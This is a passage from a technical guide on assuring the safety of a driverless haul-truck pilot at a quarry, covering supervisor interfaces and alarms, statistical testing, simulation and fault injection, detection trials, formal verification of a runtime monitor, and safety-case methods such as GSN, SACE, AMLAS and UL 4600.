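Designers should begin with the supervisor's tasks rather than the data the haulers produce. They can use the task analysis that guides staffing and training to decide what belongs on the screen. To restart hauler 3, for instance, the supervisor needs to know what the object is, whether anyone is near the hauler and whether another vehicle is approaching, but not the engine temperature. Hoem and colleagues combine such an analysis for autonomous ships with their division of situations between people and the automation.

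For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, researchers asked experts to rate how necessary each display item was, then built a display with those rated at least "nice to have". They put vehicle data over the image of the bonnet and most other items along the top edge to keep most of the video visible. Then 36 people tried a clickable version and rated it. Such ratings can reveal a confusing button, but they cannot show whether a supervisor will notice that the software is wrong.

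Alarms need stricter limits than other information because they interrupt the supervisor. In the process industries, engineers reserve the word "alarm" for events that require a timely response from the operator, and set each alarm's priority by the consequences of ignoring it and the time left to act. At the quarry, an unauthorised pick-up on the haul road would have high priority and a hauler blocking the ramp medium priority. A hauler that had stopped because of dust in a wide parking area would have low priority, and a completed trip would need no alarm.

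A common guideline for process plants is that one operator can manage about six alarms an hour. If each of the quarry's four haulers made one needless stop an hour, those stops would account for four of the six. Nobody has established an equivalent figure for driverless mines. MSHRAC, a committee that advises on mine safety research in the United States, lists how many alarms and decisions a remote operator can handle as a question for research.

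The interface should combine alarms that have a common cause. After the radio mast failure described earlier, the supervisor would need a single message covering the mast and all four haulers, with details available on request. Four stop alarms and four lost-signal alarms would give the same facts, but the supervisor would have to work out that they were connected. But grouping must not hide an unrelated event, so a slope sensor that triggers during the outage still needs its own alarm.

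Supervisors depend on the design of the room as well as the screen. A supervisor who sits with their back to the alarm screen will miss alarms even if they are well ranked. ISO 11064, the international standard for the ergonomic design of control centres, covers room layout, workstations, displays, lighting and noise, and includes principles for evaluating the result.

CRIOP, a Norwegian method for examining control centres, includes a test of how people would handle particular events. Operators, designers and safety specialists go through a scenario step by step and ask what the operator would notice, understand and do. Hoem (2022) adapted this part of the method in *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships* and tried it on a prototype interface for supervising an autonomous passenger ferry. Hoem argues that risk assessment should improve a design during development,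 instead of only checking the finished product against a target.

Suppose the quarry's team tests a scenario in which hauler 3 stops for an object and its video link then freezes. They might find that the screen keeps showing the last picture without indicating its age, and that the supervisor would approve a restart based on a picture two minutes old. Fixing this before the pilot might take a programmer a day.

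### Testing whether the supervisor understands

An examiner can use a simulator to test understanding as well as reaction time. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), researchers paused a simulation five times and asked people what each driverless ground vehicle was doing, what its situation meant and what would happen next. With this technique, known as SAGAT, an examiner can mark the answers right or wrong. At the quarry, the examiner could blank the screen and ask which haulers had stopped, why hauler 3 was waiting, and what hauler 1 would do when it reached the ramp. Because the pauses interrupt the work, response times are best measured in separate sessions.

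Good answers do not guarantee good decisions, so the simulator must also present wrong suggestions. The supervisors should practise with the display beforehand, because in the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the detailed display had no measurable benefit in the first 50 missions, but in the last 50 its users were better at telling good advice from bad.

If the quarry's safety case relies on the supervisor to catch nine dangerous suggestions in ten, the interface should pass only if all of the following hold:

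1. Supervisors reject at least 90 per cent of dangerous suggestions, and no fewer than they reject with a plain display. As with the staged hazards described earlier, 29 rejections in 29 tests would be enough.
2. They still accept most correct suggestions. Otherwise a supervisor who refused every restart would pass.
3. Even their slowest stop commands arrive within the time each hazard allows, including when an explanation is on the screen.
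4. They notice staged gaps in the data, such as a frozen picture, a dead radar or a person missing from the software's list of objects.
5. They correctly answer the questions about what the haulers are doing, why, and what comes next.

Higher trust, lower workload and good usability ratings are welcome, but they should not make up for a failure on any of these points. The standard is demanding, since people who rejected wrong advice 73 per cent of the time, like the students with the detailed display, would have about one chance in 9,000 of rejecting it 29 times out of 29.

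Like staged hazards, wrong suggestions have to be rare in the test. If one suggestion in 20 is wrong, a test with 29 wrong suggestions needs 580 in total, which take about 19 hours at two minutes each. The quarry could divide these among several supervisors, but it should examine each person's results separately, because a supervisor who approves everything could be on duty alone at night.

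## What tests before deployment can prove

A supervisor who has to catch nine hazards in ten can show this with 29 successes in 29 tests. A brake or a person detector must fail far less often, so it needs far more tests. Many of the most dangerous failures are too rare to appear before a site opens.

### Counting safe hours

Suppose a safety function fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is:

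P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

Engineers usually look for the rate at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, after n hours without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this confidence means only that, if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a failure-free run of that length would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of happening. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the function is good enough.

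To show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the boundary between performance levels c and d, the quarry needs 3 million hours without a failure. Its four haulers run 10,000 hours a year between them, so this would take 300 years. One failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. A three-month pilot provides only 2,500 hours, which cannot rule out a rate of 12 dangerous failures a year.

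Evidence gathered before a test can reduce the hours of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues start with an assessor's existing confidence that a vehicle meets a much stricter target, then make the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief. Under the rule of three, a driverless car must travel 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the fatality rate of human drivers. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that needs 69 million miles, but one who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who was 90 per cent confident that the quarry's safety function fails at most once in 100 million hours would need about 750,000 hours, or 75 years.

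Software updates make the problem worse. According to *Certified Control* (2021), any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. Zhao and colleagues let some of that evidence count towards the new version. After 69 million miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99 per cent confident that the new one is no worse needs another 19 million miles with the new one. An assessor who is 80 per cent confident needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The same calculation applies to a new location, so a hauler's record at one quarry counts at another only if someone can show that the second is no harder.

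A fall in the number of interventions cannot replace these hours. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts from such trends useful for planning but unsuitable as a direct basis for safety decisions. At the quarry, interventions might fall because the haulers had improved or because the supervisor had stopped checking them.

### Simulated scenarios

Engineers can use a simulator to create dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen. They describe a scenario, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked water cart, and vary the speed, distance and dust over thousands of runs. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes its scenarios from a hazard analysis and runs them in the driving simulator CARLA. But *AutonomyLens* (2026) describes the links between requirements, scenarios and simulation logs as often ad hoc, so a team may be unable to show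 which hazard a given run tested.

Accident records are another source of test scenarios. *Analysis of U.S. Surface Mining Haul-Truck-Related Fatalities* (Homer, Bickson and colleagues, 2022), a study from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), reviewed 54 fatal accidents with crewed trucks between 2005 and 2021. Thirteen were collisions with people, vehicles or similar objects, and a collision avoidance system was clearly relevant to ten of them. In five of those ten, the truck hit a pick-up or van in its forward path. In four, the truck was starting to move and the victim was within 15 metres. The study therefore gave priority to detecting light vehicles when a truck starts up or drives forward. Scenarios for a driverless fleet should also include the wet roads and communications failures that appear in its own accident record.

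Choosing difficult scenarios does not always find faults faster than sampling ordinary operation. Suppose the quarry can run 300 simulated encounters with people, and the software misses one person in 100 in thick dust. Dust accounts for 5 per cent of encounters in the earlier example, so a random sample would include about 15 dusty ones and have a 14 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If the team divides the tests equally among ten kinds of scenario, dust gets 30 and the chance rises to 26 per cent. But if a fault occurs only in a situation that makes up 40 per cent of ordinary encounters, the random sample would include about 120 relevant tests, compared with 30 in the equal split. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, prove that neither approach is always better.

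They also argue that covering every listed scenario leaves the remaining risk unknown. To estimate it, the team has to weight each scenario's failure rate by how often the scenario occurs:

Overall miss rate = sum of (share of encounters × miss rate)

The earlier figure of 0.3 missed people a year at the quarry comes from such a sum over two scenarios, thick dust and all other conditions. The calculation is easy, but a site that has never run driverless haulers can only guess at each scenario's share.

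The simulator may also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). They require 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The confidence is only 83 per cent, so the simulator fails, but it passes after engineers improve it. This check works for near misses but not for rare failures, because a small real sample will usually contain none. A simulator can also match the overall rate while producing failures in the wrong situations. Failures that never happen in reality waste the team's time, but a hazard missing from the simulator can kill someone.

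### Real hardware and deliberate faults

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the hauler's actual computers and brake controller to a simulated quarry. This reveals timing problems that a test of the software alone would miss, such as a stop command that waits 300 milliseconds behind camera data. The test does not include worn tyres or mud on a real lens.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to find out whether the protection works. Teams can do it in simulation, as in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), which describes a fault module for testing an autonomous racing car, or on a real machine in a closed area. The quarry might try these faults:

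| Fault | How to create it | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Switch off the radio for one hauler, then for all four, and restore it | Haulers stop, and stay still when the signal returns |
| Blinded sensor | Cover the scanner's lens with mud a little at a time | Hauler slows or stops before the scanner can no longer detect a person |
| Wrong map | Load an intersection that does not exist on the ground | A check finds the mismatch before haulers use the road |
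| Missing vehicle | Switch off a pick-up's locating device inside the zone | Nearby haulers stop |

Testing what happens when the link is restored is as important as testing its loss, because the truck at Goonyella reversed towards the excavator after communications returned. Piovaccari and colleagues describe farm machinery tests with similar faults. A French test deliberately assigns the robot a route that crosses the edge of its working area, and a Japanese test checks the safety functions when communication fails.

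Even a fault that a monitor catches in simulation needs a physical test. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris, tested in simulation and on a physical rig. Runtime monitors detected the injected faults, but the limits of real hardware affected requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. Fault injection shows whether the fleet responds correctly to a fault, but it doesn't measure how often the fault will happen, and it covers only the faults that somebody thought to inject.

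### Trials with dummies and people

Detection trials test a machine's real sensors on dummies or people. Under the University of Lincoln's *HRI* (2025) test procedure, a farm robot must pass a test on recorded images before any live trial. The *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure* (2025) then uses standing dummies, a dummy on a moving trolley, and real adults in light, dark and high-visibility clothing. Some of the adults carry boxes or stand partly hidden. The robot may stay parked throughout, which protects the volunteers but leaves vibration and braking untested. The procedure specifies light levels of 100 to 1,000 lux for camera systems, which excludes dark nights.

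Clothing deserves particular attention at a quarry because everyone there wears reflective material. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US road safety institute IIHS, reports tests of three cars at 25 mph (40 km/h, the haulers' top speed). Two did not slow for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, arranged much like those on road workers' clothing. The third avoided the dummy in every run but one.

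AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested newer cars with a dummy in a full set of workers' high-visibility clothing. The clothing did not worsen performance by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, depending on the car. A detector can therefore pass a test with a dummy in ordinary clothes and fail with one in high-visibility clothing. Haulers carry different sensors, so these results do not show that haulers would fail.

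Staged encounters produce evidence much faster than counting hours. The rule of three applies to them too, with n as the number of encounters. If the quarry stages 3,000 encounters without a miss, it shows that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000 under the conditions tested. Ordinary operation would take six years to provide that many encounters. Ten successful runs, a common number in published trials, are consistent with a miss rate as high as 26 per cent.

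Person detection needs separate test runs for each combination of posture, clothing, light and weather, and testers have to wait for the right weather. agrifoodTEF's *Testing of the person detection function of a robot*, a service at a European test facility, can therefore take from a week to a year or more. Restarts need trials too, but the Japanese tractor protocol makes its test for detecting people at start-up optional.

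### The NIOSH work on haul trucks

NIOSH has been developing ways to test collision warning and avoidance systems on crewed haul trucks. *An Overview of Methods and Parameters to Evaluate Detection Performance* (Bickson, Homer and colleagues, 2022) found that the mining industry had no widely standardised way to test these systems, which left companies reluctant to trust them. It recommends testing for both false alarms and missed hazards.

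The Australian coal industry's research programme had gone furthest. Its framework includes four kinds of encounter between two vehicles: they are clearly heading for a collision, will only just collide, will only just miss, or will pass with plenty of room. The borderline cases are the most informative, because a system that brakes for everything passes the collision tests but fails those where the vehicles would miss. The researchers judged some scenarios, such as driving towards an intersection or a drop, too dangerous to stage with an operator on board and recommended computer modelling instead.

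They also proposed reducing the number of runs with a statistical design known as a Taguchi array. Testing every combination of seven variables with two settings each would take 128 runs, but the array needs only 8. Eight runs are enough to estimate the effect of each variable separately, but not to reliably detect a failure that happens only when, for instance, darkness and dust occur together.

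In *Validation of Targets for Use in Evaluating Haul Truck Collision Warning*, Girman, Jobes and Zhang examined whether a cheap stand-in can replace a real pick-up in collision-warning tests. They drove a radar-equipped vehicle at 10 mph (16 km/h) towards a pick-up, an inflatable truck, a small unmanned vehicle carrying a metal cylinder, and a wooden box covered in sheet metal, making ten runs at each target in good weather. Within 25 metres, the radar's average distance error was 0.4 metres for the box, 0.8 for the unmanned vehicle, 0.9 for the pick-up and 1.4 for the inflatable truck. A quarry that tested only with the metal-covered box would therefore overestimate how accurately this radar tracks a pick-up.

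The range results matter more for safety. The radar had a nominal range of 30 metres but often failed to detect targets beyond about 25. On a tight curve, it could not detect the target until it was less than 4 metres away. With the braking assumed earlier, a hauler needs 30 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 6 metres from 16 km/h. This radar alone therefore could not protect a pick-up from a hauler travelling at 40 km/h, or at 16 km/h on a tight curve. The tests covered only one model, a warning aid for drivers, and did not include rain, dust or fog.

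### Running in shadow

Before handing over control, a quarry can run the driverless software on crewed trucks, so that it calculates what it would do while a person does the driving. Engineers then review every disagreement between the software and the driver. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, either the software reacted to dust or the driver missed something. This shadow running exposes the software to the site's real roads, weather and traffic at almost no extra risk. It also shows how often each scenario occurs, which is needed for the weighted calculation of risk.

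The main weakness of shadow running is that the software's choices have no consequences. If the software would have taken a bend too fast, the driver still slows down, so the software's next decision starts from a safe position. People nearby also behave as they would around a crewed truck, for instance by waving to the driver before crossing. When the software and the driver both miss a person, comparing their decisions doesn't reveal the error, so the team needs an independent record, such as the positions of everyone on site. Shadow running also doesn't test the supervisor, because the software isn't controlling anything that needs supervision.

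### What a formal proof covers

Tests sample the situations a program may meet, while a mathematical proof can cover all the inputs it might receive. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote a runtime monitor for robots that work beside people and proved properties of its decision logic in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The monitor works as follows:

1. It compares the distance between person and robot with a warning distance and a shorter stop distance. The result is a risk level of safe, warning or danger.
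2. It raises the level if other readings require it. Excessive speed makes the level at least warning, excessive contact force makes it at least danger, and an emergency signal makes it emergency.
3. It selects the matching action, which is to continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop.

Rashid proved three main theorems about the monitor for every possible combination of settings and readings. The monitor always chooses an action that the safety policy permits at that risk level. It lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the level is safe. It also always chooses the mildest permitted action, so it never stops the robot when slowing down would satisfy the policy. Rashid also ran the monitor on seven example states. In one, the person was at a safe distance but the robot was moving too fast, and the monitor slowed the robot as intended. The proofs are about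 the same code that runs, so nobody has to show that a separate program matches the mathematics.

Rashid's proof excludes sensing and takes the sensor readings as given. Like the runtime monitors described earlier, Rashid's monitor cannot protect a person whom the sensors fail to detect. Rashid has not yet connected it to a physical robot or live sensors.

The theorems also hold whatever distances the engineers choose, even a stop distance of zero. A hauler that needs 30 metres to stop could have its stop distance set at 25, satisfy all three theorems and still hit someone. The monitor evaluates each moment separately, so the proof does not cover whether the machine stops in time. The proof rules out mistakes in the decision logic, but the sensors, thresholds and brakes need other kinds of evidence.

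### Testing the supervisor and the machines together

Testing a machine and its supervisor separately can make a fleet look safer than it is. Suppose the hauler's detector misses 5 staged hazards in 100 and the supervisor misses 10 in 100. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same hazard in 1 case in 200. If a shared cause such as dust makes the supervisor miss 60 per cent of the hazards that the detector misses, both miss 3 in 100, six times as many.

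The quarry therefore needs to find out how supervisors perform when the machine has already failed. One design uses the real control room software with four simulated haulers:

1. The supervisor does a normal two-hour session, with restarts, radio calls and reports to write.
2. At an unpredictable moment, the examiner makes one hauler blind to a hazard, for example by deleting a stray pick-up from its list of objects. Everything else keeps running, including the network delay and any alarms from other haulers.
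3. The software records when the supervisor acts, when the hauler receives the command and where it stops. If the hauler reaches the pick-up, the trial is a failure even if the supervisor pressed stop.
4. Some sessions contain no fault, so that the examiner can count needless stops.

With eight supervisors and five faults each, the quarry would have 40 trials after 80 hours of sessions with faults. If three trials fail, the observed failure rate is 7.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 20 per cent. The true rate could be far below the 10 per cent implied by the customary success rate of nine in ten, or twice as high. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many trials. The real uncertainty is greater because the calculation treats the trials as independent, and five trials with the same person are likely to have similar results.

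Like the staged hazards described earlier, such frequent faults keep supervisors unusually alert, so the quarry should report the supervisors' first trials separately. There would be only eight of these, and even if all eight succeeded, the true failure rate could still be 31 per cent.

### Statistical proof or a reasoned argument

Some safety researchers want a number for the remaining risk, with a stated level of confidence. Their best argument is that a team can gather a lot of other evidence without learning that number. For example, it can run a million simulated scenarios, fix every fault it finds and still not know how often the fleet will hurt someone. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing many such faults makes hardly any difference to safety.

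Others reply that demanding statistical proof would keep every new fleet off every site, including fleets safer than the crewed trucks they replace. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that validating a car's decisions by counting miles is infeasible, and proposes a formal model of safe driving instead. McDermid and colleagues combine testing with analysis of the operating context, the hazards, the design and the possible failures. They consider it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay within its operating limits, so they also require evidence of what it does outside them. For example, a million safe hours in dry weather would not show what a system meant only for dry weather does in rain.

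Zhao and colleagues agree with their opponents that testing alone cannot demonstrate very high reliability. They want to include the other evidence in the calculation as prior confidence, while their opponents are content to describe it in words. The prior is hard to justify. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues suggested starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of safety faults. A first driverless fleet may have no such history to draw on, and a prior of 90 per cent would then be little more than an opinion.

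After a faultless three-month pilot, statistics alone support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that dangerous failures happen less often than about once in 800 hours, if the software and conditions stay the same. Mixed evidence can also support the claims that the team looked for hazards systematically, that the fleet responded correctly to each injected fault, and that the decision logic is correct if its inputs are. It can include measured miss rates for the detector and the supervisor in the conditions tested. Nobody can honestly combine this evidence into a figure of "one failure in a million hours" without stating which parts of the figure come from measurement and which from judgement.

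Keeping people away from the haulers makes the statistical claim much easier to support. Suppose the quarry wants the detector to miss a person in a hauler's path at most once in a hundred years. With 500 encounters a year, the detector may miss only one in 50,000, and showing this would take 150,000 faultless trials. If gates and separate roads prevent 99 of every 100 encounters, only five a year remain. The detector may then miss one in 500, and 1,500 faultless trials are enough. The quarry would also have to show that the gates and roads work that well, and that the remaining encounters are no harder to detect than the ones it staged.

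## The safety case for a pilot deployment

Suppose the quarry has staged 300 encounters between a person and a hauler without a miss, and its supervisors have caught all 29 staged hazards. The site manager still has to decide whether the haulers may start work. A safety case lays out the reasoning from such results to the decision, so that people who did not run the tests can check it.

### Claims, evidence and argument

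A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "a hauler stops before it reaches a vehicle in its path". The context is the particular hauler, software version, road and speed that the claim covers. Evidence can be a test report, a calculation or an inspection record, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim. An assumption is something the case relies on without proof, for example that pick-up drivers leave their locating devices switched on.

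The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out, because successful trials can look convincing without it. If 300 successful trials all took place in clear weather, the reader needs to know why anyone should expect the same result in dust.

Many engineers draw their safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, Version 3 (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021), defines the symbols. Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how the argument divides a goal into smaller ones. Circles contain solutions, which refer to the evidence. Rounded boxes contain context, and ovals marked A contain assumptions. Arrows link each goal to its support and its context, and a diamond under a goal means that the argument for it is unfinished.

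Written as a list, part of the quarry's diagram might read:

- **Goal:** A hauler that loses its radio link does not endanger anyone.
  - **Context:** The software version and route of the pilot.
  - **Assumption:** Nobody has bypassed the link timer on a hauler.
  - **Strategy:** Argue separately about losing the link and regaining it.
    - **Goal:** The hauler starts to brake within one second of losing the link. **Solution:** Records of 40 switch-off tests.
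    - **Goal:** It stays still when the link returns, until the supervisor restarts it. **Solution:** The same tests, and a review of the restart software.

A reviewer who knows the accident record could notice that none of these goals covers trucks that stop because other vehicles nearby have lost contact, as happened in the Western Australian near miss of December 2019. The reviewer might also ask why 40 tests are enough. GSN marks such a point with a small black square on the arrow, which refers to a separate argument about confidence.

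### Who requires a safety case

In Britain, the operator of an offshore oil or gas installation needs a safety case that the regulator has accepted. This rule followed the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. Nuclear site licences impose a similar duty.

European Union law has no such rule for driverless machinery. The manufacturer compiles a technical file, which includes the risk assessment and test results, and declares that the machine meets the Machinery Regulation. The file is about the product, so it cannot show that four haulers are safe on a particular ramp. An employer who runs a quarry must also write a safety and health document before work starts and revise it after major changes. The two documents contain much of the material for a safety case, but neither has to include a complete argument that the evidence is sufficient.

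Western Australia used site approval for driverless machines. Under its 2015 code, a company introducing them at an existing mine was expected to submit an addendum to its project management plan. The Department of Mines and Petroleum listed what the plan should contain, including the system's limitations, its layers of protection, the commissioning process, training and the means of investigating failures. The state has since replaced the Act behind this procedure.

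Customers can also ask for a safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence does so for military equipment, and a quarry operator could make one a condition of buying the haulers. The operator would then have to settle who writes which part, because it knows the ramp but relies on the supplier for knowledge of the brakes.

### How the main methods treat the supervisor

The most detailed method for a whole machine is the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues; current version 1.1, July 2026). It divides the top claim into two parts, that the machine is sufficiently safe within its operating limits and that it remains so outside them.

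The second half of the claim matters because a machine can leave its limits without moving, for instance when rain starts. The machine has to detect the boundary, often through a substitute measurement. In one of SACE's examples, a car treats the fastest setting of its automatic wipers as a sign that the rain is too heavy. A hauler cannot measure the grip of a ramp before driving on it, so the quarry might combine a rain gauge with a record of where the water cart has sprayed. The engineers have to examine what happens if the system detects the boundary too late, reports it by mistake, or switches back and forth in a shower. A stricter working limit and a minimum waiting time help with these problems.

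SACE allows a machine to hand control to a person, but it warns that a driver who takes over an automated car can need about 35 seconds to steer it steadily. It also warns about unsafe overrides. If a hauler moves to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crack that the supervisor cannot see, the supervisor may stop it on the weak ground. The safety case therefore has to state who has authority at each moment, and whether the supervisor can understand the machine well enough to use that authority.

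Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to individual machines and to work done before deployment. The quarry would have to add an analysis of the fleet, like the one at Volvo's Electric Site, and a plan for managing safety during operation.

A companion method, AMLAS, covers components that use machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published version 1 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) is a later journal account that works through an object detector for driving. AMLAS starts with the component's role in the machine and the safety requirements that follow from it. The team then has to justify its data, how it trained and tested the model, and how it installed the component in the machine.

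McDermid and colleagues say the data need to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If the quarry's detector learned from 10,000 pictures of standing people and 50 of kneeling ones, its data would not be balanced. The supervisor is not part of the detector, so the safety case for the whole machine has to explain what happens when the detector is wrong.

McDermid and colleagues also describe two analyses that connect SACE with AMLAS. One identifies errors in how the machine perceives its surroundings, and the other identifies decisions that would be dangerous even if its perception were perfect. If a hauler correctly detects a fitter but passes a metre away at 40 km/h, the mistake is in its decision, and better sensors would not correct it.

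UL 4600, an American standard built around the safety case, leaves out the supervisor almost entirely. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that a vehicle operates without human supervision and that nobody is expected to intervene. It excludes how well a person stays vigilant or takes over. The edition added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), and UL also counts mining and farming among the standard's applications. The safety case can cover a team of vehicles and the infrastructure it relies on. The quarry could use UL 4600 to argue that its haulers would be safe with nobody in the control room, but it would need another method for any claim about the supervisor.

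The mining industry's own white paper, the Global Mining Guidelines Group's *System Safety for Autonomous Mining* (2021), gives people a much larger role. Staff of BHP and Rio Tinto led the project, and the group does not intend the paper as direct guidance. The paper lists 15 things that a safety case should show, including that the designers have considered human factors in both normal and degraded operation. It treats the number of machines per supervisor, the interface and the training as one decision, because changing any of them affects the supervisor's workload and awareness. Staff also have to know the technology well enough to recognise when to override it.

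The Global Mining Guidelines Group considers a safety case unlikely to be able to credit learned software with a significant reduction in risk, so independent conventional software, mechanical devices or procedures have to provide that reduction. The group suggests up to three versions of the case: a preliminary one after the team has set the requirements, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one just before use. Only the operational version is essential, but the earlier ones can reveal a missing safeguard while it is still easy to add.

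### What British regulators expect

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-day workshop at the University of Manchester in September 2024. The speakers came from Britain's regulators for workplace safety, nuclear power, shipping, aviation and the environment, and from the rail industry's safety standards body.

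The organisers asked what makes an autonomous inspection robot hard to assure, what evidence its safety case should contain, and how the case should differ from one for a machine that a person operates. The six talks dealt with the first two questions. Groups with members from industry, universities and the regulators then discussed all three, using four examples:

- **Rail.** A wheeled robot looks for landslips beside the track. The group wanted proof that it would not stray into operational areas, and high-integrity collision avoidance. It noted that people often deal with trespassers better than robots do.
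- **Nuclear.** A small vehicle photographs a room containing radioactive material. The group wanted the autonomy claims confined to the parts that are actually autonomous, with hardware to compensate for software errors.
- **Underwater.** Two robots inspect and grip the poles of a pier. The group asked for reliable sensing in different waters, steady performance over repeated tasks, and clear accountability if something goes wrong.
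- **Drones.** An aircraft finds fires and sprays them. The group wanted the case to cover unsafe decisions as well as technical failures, along with cyberattacks.

Across the sectors, participants wanted a mix of simulation, physical tests and real-world trials. They asked for evidence that operators can intervene effectively and for safety mechanisms that work when no human is overseeing the machine. To meet both demands, the quarry would have to show that the supervisor can stop a hauler and that the hauler protects people if the supervisor does nothing.

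Participants also wanted the safety case to start early and to record the alternatives the designers had considered. For example, if the quarry decides against a separate road for pick-ups, the case should give the reason.

Abeywickrama and colleagues grouped the answers by theme to keep the regulators anonymous and did not count how many held each view, so a demand in the report may come from one regulator or all six. The workshop is useful evidence of what an assessor may ask for, but it did not test whether safety cases of this kind prevent accidents.

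### A partial safety case for the quarry

The quarry's top claim could be "During the three-month pilot, the driverless haulers are at least as safe for everyone on site as crewed trucks on the same road." This follows the standard in Western Australia's 2015 code, with the words "for everyone" added. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people who bear it. At the quarry, the engineers and the manager judge a risk that the fitters bear, so a lower average injury rate would not be enough if the fitters' own risk rose.

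People may also judge the haulers more strictly than the average suggests. Philip Koopman, an American specialist in the safety of driverless vehicles, offers the hypothesis in slides from 2025 that people judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves as drivers. Koopman (2025) also argues that a safety case is incomplete until it establishes who prevents misuse and who deals with a vehicle that has left its intended environment. The quarry's operating limits therefore need an owner as well as a number:

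- **Place:** one surveyed route between the face and the crusher. The surveyor confirms the map each morning.
- **Speed:** 25 km/h on level ground and 15 km/h on the ramp, which the haulers enforce.
- **Conditions:** daylight, a dry road and no thick dust. A rain gauge and a dust sensor stop the haulers, and the supervisor can do so earlier. After watering, the haulers stay off the ramp until the grader driver has checked its grip.
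- **Traffic:** every crewed vehicle has a working locating device, which the gate checks. No hauler moves in a section where somebody is on foot.
- **Supervision:** one supervisor on duty and a second trained person who takes over every half-hour. The shift manager may not start the haulers without both.

SACE describes a hazardous scenario as a situation, the relevant state of the surroundings and a decision by the machine. "Collision with a person" is too vague for this purpose. The quarry's list, based on accidents that have already happened elsewhere and on the earlier examples, might begin as follows:

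1. A radio link returns while a fitter is walking up to a stopped hauler, and the hauler moves off.
2. A hauler turns at a junction where a pick-up driver does not expect it.
3. A hauler reverses towards an excavator whose operator has left the cab.
4. Sudden rain wets the ramp, and a loaded hauler continues down it.
5. The edge of the ramp starts to give way, and a hauler drives towards it.
6. The fleet management system sends two haulers towards each other.
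7. A hauler stops on the ramp while an ambulance needs to pass.

Five sub-claims then divide the work of controlling these hazards:

| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | A hauler stops short of any vehicle in its path | Reliability calculations, staged approaches, tests with blinded sensors | 2, 3, 6 |
| Zone | Nobody is on foot where a hauler can move | Ground survey, gate trials, lock-out checks | 1, 3 |
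| Supervisor | The supervisor catches at least nine in ten hazards that take a minute or more to develop | 29 staged hazards caught out of 29, shift rosters | 4, 5, 7 |
| Interface | Supervisors reject at least nine in ten unsafe restarts | 29 rejections out of 29 in the simulator | 1, 3 |
| Communications | Haulers stop when the link fails and stay still when it returns | Switch-off tests on every stretch of road | 1, 3 |

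The safety case is weak for hazards 4, 5 and 7, which the last column shows depend on the supervisor alone. Rain can arrive faster than a supervisor can react. The rain gauge adds a second safeguard against hazard 4, and a sensor in the slope could do the same for hazard 5. For the ambulance, the quarry needs parking places along the ramp and a rescue drill.

Hazards 1 and 3 each have at least three sub-claims, but their safeguards may share a single point of failure. One radio mast may carry the stop commands, the camera pictures and the positions of the pick-ups. If it fails, the supervisor loses the camera pictures and the zone stops receiving the pick-ups' positions at the same moment. The remaining safeguards are the timer on each hauler, which doesn't need the mast, and the fitter's padlock. The safety case should provide its strongest evidence for these two.

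With the hazards laid out this way, the disagreement about what safety should depend on can be considered one hazard at a time. The pilot relies mainly on the machine at a junction, on keeping people and machines apart when a fitter enters the working area, and on the supervisor when the ground begins to move.

### The claim the quarry cannot yet support

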